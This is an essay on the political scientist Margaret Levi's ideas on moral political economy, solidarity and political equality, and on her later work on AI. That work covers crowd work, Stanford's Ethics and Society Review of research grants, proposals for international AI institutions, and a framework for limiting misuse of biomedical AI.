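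In *A Moral Political Economy* (2021), Levi and Federica Carugati, a scholar of ancient Athenian institutions, reject the assumption that people are narrowly self-interested and ask what an economy designed without it would look like. They also reject the idea that an economy can be morally neutral. They argue that every economic system reflects choices about who owes what to whom, and that a moral political economy makes those choices explicit.

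Levi's 2019 chapter gives a short history of such choices. Landlords once had responsibilities toward the peasants who worked their land, but industrial and agricultural change ended those responsibilities. By the mid-twentieth century, most industrial countries had created labor rights and public benefits that spread the gains from growth more widely. Neoliberalism, the program of freer markets and smaller government associated with the economists Friedrich von Hayek and Milton Friedman, then weakened the idea that employers have obligations to their workers. Levi does not propose returning to the postwar system. Even at its height, the American labor movement failed to represent farm workers, domestic workers and many others in low-paid services.

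The alternative starts from the view that humans are social animals who benefit from cooperation. In *Mobilizing in the Interest of Others*, Levi and Ugolnik (2023) want organizations and rules that make it easier for people to act on common interests across racial and political divisions. Levi's suggestions include new labor laws and a stronger safety net, possibly with a universal basic income. She also admires the work of Hilary Cottam, a British designer of social services. A poor family with several problems may deal with ten or twenty officials who never speak to one another. Cottam starts with what the family says it needs and has the officials work together to provide it.

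By then Levi had moved some way from rational choice, and she told Carroll that she no longer considered herself a practitioner. Psychologists had shown too many ways people depart from rationality, and the theory explained too little about groups. The move adds to the risk, already present in her earlier work, of explaining any behavior after the fact. A framework in which people are sometimes selfish and sometimes generous needs to explain when they will be selfish and when generous, and the union study is still Levi's most detailed attempt to do so. Carroll suggested that the idea sounded a bit utopian. Levi agreed that it was "very utopian," but said the unions were "proof of the possible."

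Strong solidarity can also be harmful. In *Entwined Fates*, a conversation published by the online magazine Edge, Levi acknowledges that the Nazis in a Munich beer hall formed a community of fate too. She distinguishes an "inclusive and expansive" community from an "exclusive and narrowing" one. The distinction identifies the better kind but doesn't explain why a group becomes one or the other. The dockworkers' rules offer part of an explanation, because open debate exposes members to facts and people they would otherwise ignore. But members can still vote to keep outsiders out. Union members may give up a day's pay for peasants in Manchuria and still have a strong interest in keeping local rivals out of their jobs.

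In *An Expanded Community Of Fate*, a 2020 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Levi wrote that COVID-19 had created such a community and that it might become the basis for a new moral political economy. But in *Expanding the Community of Fate by Expanding the Community of Care*, Levi (2025) wrote, "I was wrong." In the United States and many other countries, politicians had used the crisis to deepen divisions. Taiwan was among the exceptions, and Levi credits the way it managed the threat. These cases suggest that a common danger is not enough to unite people unless their leaders treat it as common.

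The 2025 essay in *Dædalus* proposes care as a better starting point. Everyone has been a baby, and most people will at some time look after a child, a sick relative or a frail parent. Levi argues that governments could use this shared experience to build wider solidarity. They would help pay for care, make sure that caregivers are competent and safe, and listen to the people who receive care and those close to them. As with taxes, people would have to believe that the government keeps its promises, acts fairly and catches those who abuse the system.

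Unlike a pandemic, the need for care never ends, but it may not unite people any better. Someone can be devoted to an aging parent and still object to paying for the care of a stranger's parent. Levi acknowledges that people disagree intensely about who deserves care and who should pay for it. The essay gives no example comparable to the dockworkers of people making sacrifices for strangers because they had cared for relatives.

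### Political equality

A community that shares its burdens also has to decide whose views count, which is the subject of a book Levi is writing with Beramendi and Besley. In *Political Equality* (2022), the three proposed "equal consideration" as the democratic ideal and argued that political inequality cannot be reduced to differences in income or wealth. A country can therefore reduce political inequality without making everyone equally rich, by limiting what money can buy in politics.

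Their more recent article, *Principles of Political Equality and the Logic of Power* (2026), adds freedom from domination to the ideal. It begins with an idealized direct democracy, then turns to representative government. Beramendi and colleagues conclude that political equality requires inclusiveness, anonymity and representativeness.

Anonymity is the least familiar of these conditions. In voting theory, a rule is anonymous if the result stays the same when two voters swap ballots. Suppose a rich donor wants lower property taxes, a bus driver wants more buses, and the city cuts the taxes. If the city would have bought the buses had the two swapped opinions, its decision depended on who held which opinion, even though each had one vote. Inclusiveness is a separate requirement because a rule could treat all voters alike while denying women the vote. Representativeness matters when citizens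 elect officials to decide for them, since those officials may not do what the citizens want.

The conditions may be hard to measure. Nobody can observe what the city would have done if the donor and the driver had swapped opinions, so researchers have to compare many decisions on which rich and poor disagreed. When both groups want the same policy, its adoption shows little about whose opinion counted. In the Hayek Program Podcast's *2024 Markets and Society Conference Keynote*, Levi recommended adding surveys of how empowered people feel and studies of their social networks. These could help identify the silent groups that concerned Bachrach, Levi's teacher at Bryn Mawr.

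## How Levi came to write on AI

### From piecework to research ethics

Levi came to AI through the study of labor. In 2017, while directing CASBS, she published *Examining Crowd Work and Gig Work Through the Historical Lens of Piecework* with Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, two computer scientists at Stanford. In crowd work, a company or researcher splits a job into small tasks and offers them online to anyone who will do them, perhaps paying a few cents for each photograph labeled. Workers are paid by the task, not by the hour, so crowd work is a form of piecework, which was common around the start of the twentieth century.

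The three used that history to ask how complex crowd work can become, how finely an employer can divide it, and what it will be like for the workers. One of their examples is the nineteenth-century astronomer George Airy, who broke long calculations into steps simple enough for young men with basic algebra. Piecework is much older than crowd work, so there is a longer record of what employers could divide and check, and of how workers responded. But the comparison has limits, because a website can record every click at almost no cost and its workers may never meet. Monitoring is therefore probably easier now, and organizing harder.

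The paper is about work, but crowd workers also help to build AI. Levi and her colleagues point out in *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala et al., 2021) that AI systems rely on many unseen and often underpaid people to produce their data.

Bernstein described how the later collaboration began in an interview published by the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. Debra Satz, a Stanford philosopher, had remarked in an email about a rejected grant that ethics boards looked at risks to the people in a study but not to society. Bernstein turned the remark into an idea for a new kind of review, then contacted Levi, who "had a strong interest in societal impacts of AI" and had been pursuing similar goals in the social sciences. When asked how the group formed, Levi said that all its professors had been promoting broader research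 standards in their own fields. She gave no personal reason for turning to AI. Her main publications on AI all have co-authors, so they are poor evidence of her own views on its risks.

### Why ordinary ethics boards miss harms to society

American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs) to protect people who take part in research. The boards grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. A board asks whether participants gave consent and whether their data are safe.

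Much AI research has no participants in this sense. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, explains that many ethics guidelines also exempt work that uses public or repurposed data. A team could therefore train a face-recognition system on existing photographs without a full ethics review, even if a government might later use the system to find dissidents.

When an American board does review a project, federal rules restrict what it can weigh. Under the regulation, quoted in Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research." Without some limit, a board could block nearly anything, since almost any discovery could do harm somewhere. But of the 22 countries surveyed in *International scope of biomedical research ethics review* (2024), only the United States prohibits boards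 from considering implications for society, while eight require it and thirteen permit it. The survey covers rules for biomedical research, and a board that may consider these harms does not necessarily do so.

### How the Ethics and Society Review works

Most AI researchers at Stanford can avoid the ordinary board, but many of them need funding. So Levi, Bernstein, Satz and the bioethicist David Magnus arranged for the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) to withhold its grants until researchers had completed the Ethics and Society Review (ESR).

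Applicants submit a statement, usually about a page long, with their proposal. They describe the main risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows them. One group proposing AI tutors for schools wrote that its tools would help teachers do more and would work alone only where no human teacher was available.

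HAI then judged the proposals on their merits and sent the review panel only those it wanted to fund. At least two panelists read each proposal, including one who knew the general field and one from a different discipline. They wrote comments and scored their level of concern from 1 to 5. The scores, which the researchers did not see, helped the panel choose which projects to discuss as a group.

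The panel worried that schools might use the AI tutors to replace teachers and that the data might leave out some kinds of students. It was also concerned about the goal the system would learn to pursue. A program rewarded for keeping students enrolled may concentrate on those who would probably have stayed anyway and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poorer.

The panel cleared some projects at this point and gave the researchers optional comments. Other teams had to reply, and a chair then worked with them by email or in a meeting. The panel recommended the tutoring project after the team promised to design for a classroom with a teacher present, test the system with diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity. HAI made the final decision on each grant and released the money once the process was complete. The panel could recommend against funding, but in the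 first year it eventually supported every project.

Levi called this "more of a collaborative than a compliance model." It also resembles the quasi-voluntary compliance she described in her work on taxes, since researchers are supposed to cooperate willingly but lose the money if they refuse. But a tax office can come back the following year, while the panel has much less power to make researchers keep their promises once the grant has gone out.

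Those promises can also be modest. A team developing sensors to detect stress at work recognized that oppressive employers might misuse them. After the panel twice asked for more detail, the researchers agreed to explain the design's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. These explanations might influence other engineers, but they would not stop an employer from buying a version without the protections.

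### What the first year showed

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects (29%) for at least one reply. Three of those ten had to reply more than once.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the seed-grant researchers. Of those who responded, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The journal version of the paper, *Ethics and society review*, gives 95% confidence intervals of 37 to 77% for the first figure and 87 to 100% for the second. Among researchers who had not had to revise anything, though, 37% would take part again only if required.

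The percentages imply only 26 respondents, 15 of whom reported an influence. The respondents came from 23 of the 35 projects, and the confidence interval does not account for the possibility that people who liked the review were more likely to answer. If one researcher from each of the other 12 projects had replied, the share reporting an influence would have been 39% if none of them had felt one and 71% if all had.

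The survey also relied on researchers' self-reports and had no comparison group. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know the researchers' attitudes beforehand and that a few had applied to the program because of the review. Some of the reported changes might have happened anyway, since projects often change between the proposal and the actual work. In interviews covering fifteen projects, only four people could point to a concrete change, though one of these changes was large. A team studying well-being in buildings considered making privacy its main research question.

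The panel's written comments are better evidence that the review adds something, because they don't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, including 18 of the 25 that passed without revision, panelists raised risks that the researchers had not mentioned. But the comments don't show whether these additional risks were serious or whether the finished projects were safer. HAI could test the review more rigorously by randomly choosing which projects receive the panel's comments and asking outside experts to compare the final designs without knowing which had received them.

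One researcher who went through several rounds thought the last reply was "busy work" and could not see how the process differed from an ordinary ethics board. Another did not get the help they wanted with the hardest part, deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its risks. A third questioned how much authority the panel should have to block a project if it would not share the blame when an approved one went wrong.

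The review has since become a regular part of HAI's grants. By November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds, according to a letter Levi co-signed (Stanford HAI, 2024). The most common risk was bias, which came up in 80% of HAI projects, followed by deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society now houses the review.

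The ESR was still operating in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call for proposals due that August, offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. Applicants must include a one-page ESR statement, and the panel's recommendations are among the selection criteria. Winners must file a final report on their findings, impact and plans, but are not required to report whether they kept their ethics commitments.

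### International institutions for advanced AI

The Stanford review depends on a funder that can withhold money, and no one has similar power over every government and company developing AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published in July, considers what international organizations might do instead. Levi was one of its eleven authors. Of the others, three worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and one was a contractor for OpenAI. The paper does not say who contributed what, so none of its proposals can be taken as Levi's personal view.

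Ho and colleagues argue for international action on the grounds that national rules cannot contain the risks. Someone in one country can use an AI system built in another to attack a third. Governments may also hesitate to regulate their own companies for fear of falling behind. They describe four possible institutions but do not claim these are the best ones.

A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish what is known about the technology's benefits and risks. The main precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose recent assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers. There was much less research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, so governments would find it easier to influence the conclusions to suit their own interests. Including more countries would make the commission more legitimate but could also make agreement harder.

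An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check that they comply. One model is the International Civil Aviation Organization. Countries can keep out flights from places that do not meet its standards, and they might similarly refuse AI from countries without certification. The paper's model for closer inspection is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, so inspectors might be able to find large projects by monitoring data centers. The authors admit that international standards usually take a long time to write, while AI changes quickly, and that states may not want to join. It is also hard to decide which systems to cover when billions of people already use AI.

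A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and make them available to countries that might otherwise go without. Gavi, which helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, is one precedent. But unlike a vaccine, which has one main use, an AI system that can help design medicines may also help design poisons. Access alone might also do little for a country that lacks reliable internet service or people with the right training.

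The last proposal is an AI Safety Project, a large joint research effort to make AI reliable and harder to misuse. The authors compare it to CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its researchers would need access to the leading companies' models, which the companies might refuse for fear of theft. The project could also draw safety experts away from the organizations building the most powerful systems.

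One serious problem with these proposals is unequal bargaining power. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to AI or computing power could be a reward for joining the governance regime. This would give poorer countries a reason to join, but a government that cannot get the technology any other way has little freedom to refuse. Levi raised a similar objection to the language of bargaining in her 2006 address. Countries that accept rules on such terms may comply only where inspectors can check. Ho and colleagues recognize that the organization would need legitimacy but say it is unclear which procedures would provide it, which is a large gap by Levi's own account of trustworthy government.

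By late 2026 the commission had the closest counterparts. In 2023, governments at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain, commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, one of Levi's co-authors. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

The safety project has partial counterparts in national institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute was still publishing research on leading models in December 2026, including *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. These institutes cooperate through a network, but the network is far from a shared laboratory with its own staff and computers.

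The other two proposals have weaker counterparts. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the early summits with persuading leading companies to adopt safety frameworks. But those commitments were voluntary, and the European Union's binding rules apply only to its own market. Current AI, a partnership launched at the Paris summit in 2025, funds AI projects in the public interest, which is a much smaller task than supplying poorer countries with the most advanced systems. The summits cannot be attributed to the 2023 paper, because proposals for international AI bodies were already circulating when it appeared.

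### Misuse in biomedical research

Levi's next major AI paper grew out of a case that came before the ESR. Researchers wanted to build a program that would predict whether new chemicals were toxic. While writing their statement, they realized that someone could use it to find poisons. They promised to publicize its proper uses and monitor how people used it. The panel thought such a tool would attract malicious users and encouraged the researchers to do more. They consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back to the ESR for help.

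The result was *Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence* (Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues, 2024), whose 22 authors include Levi, Satz and Magnus. The framework gives researchers an order in which to look for solutions. They begin with existing ethical frameworks and regulations, then look for ready-made AI tools that would reduce the danger. If these are not enough, they build protections into their own system. If the risks still outweigh the benefits, they should find another way to answer the research question or choose a different question.

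A hospital might want cameras to detect when patients fall. The researchers would start with privacy law and the rules on consent, then might add existing software that blurs faces. They could also design the system to record only the outlines of bodies. If someone could still use it to track staff or patients, the researchers might try a floor pressure sensor instead.

The order makes practical sense, because a solution that already exists usually takes fewer resources than a new one, and other people have had time to find its faults. It gives less guidance on when to stop a project. The researchers have to judge whether the remaining risks are too great, even though they have the most to lose by abandoning it. Outside review would help, as it did in the toxicity case.

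Many developers have not taken even the earlier steps. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* cites an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse. It also notes that most debate has been about tests and safeguards that apply only after a model exists. Artem Trotsyuk, the framework's lead author, told Hadly, who was writing for HAI, that he hoped policymakers, too, would use the framework as a starting point.

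### The 2025 essays and the case for wider review

Stanford University's profile of Levi lists two publications from 2025 that continue these interests. *Technology & the Dynamics of Care for Older People* appeared in the same issue of *Dædalus* as her essay on care and the community of fate. Care technology also raises questions about work, since a device that alerts a family when their father falls may also monitor the aide who looks after him.

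*Looking Beyond the IRB*, in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, returns to research ethics, which Levi and her ESR colleagues had recently raised with the National Science Foundation in the letter of November 2024. The foundation already asks applicants to explain how their work might benefit society. The letter proposes that it also ask about possible harms and add reviewers who can judge the answers. Others have taken up the idea of involving funders. *Vulnerability in research ethics* recommends that funders require ethical reflection in proposals, designs and final reports, and cites the Stanford review as a successful example.

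A national requirement would reach far more researchers than one university's grants, but it would be harder to run as a conversation. The letter suggests adding one or two people to existing panels, which would save time, but several Stanford researchers who had to revise their statements said the exchange with the panel was the most useful part.
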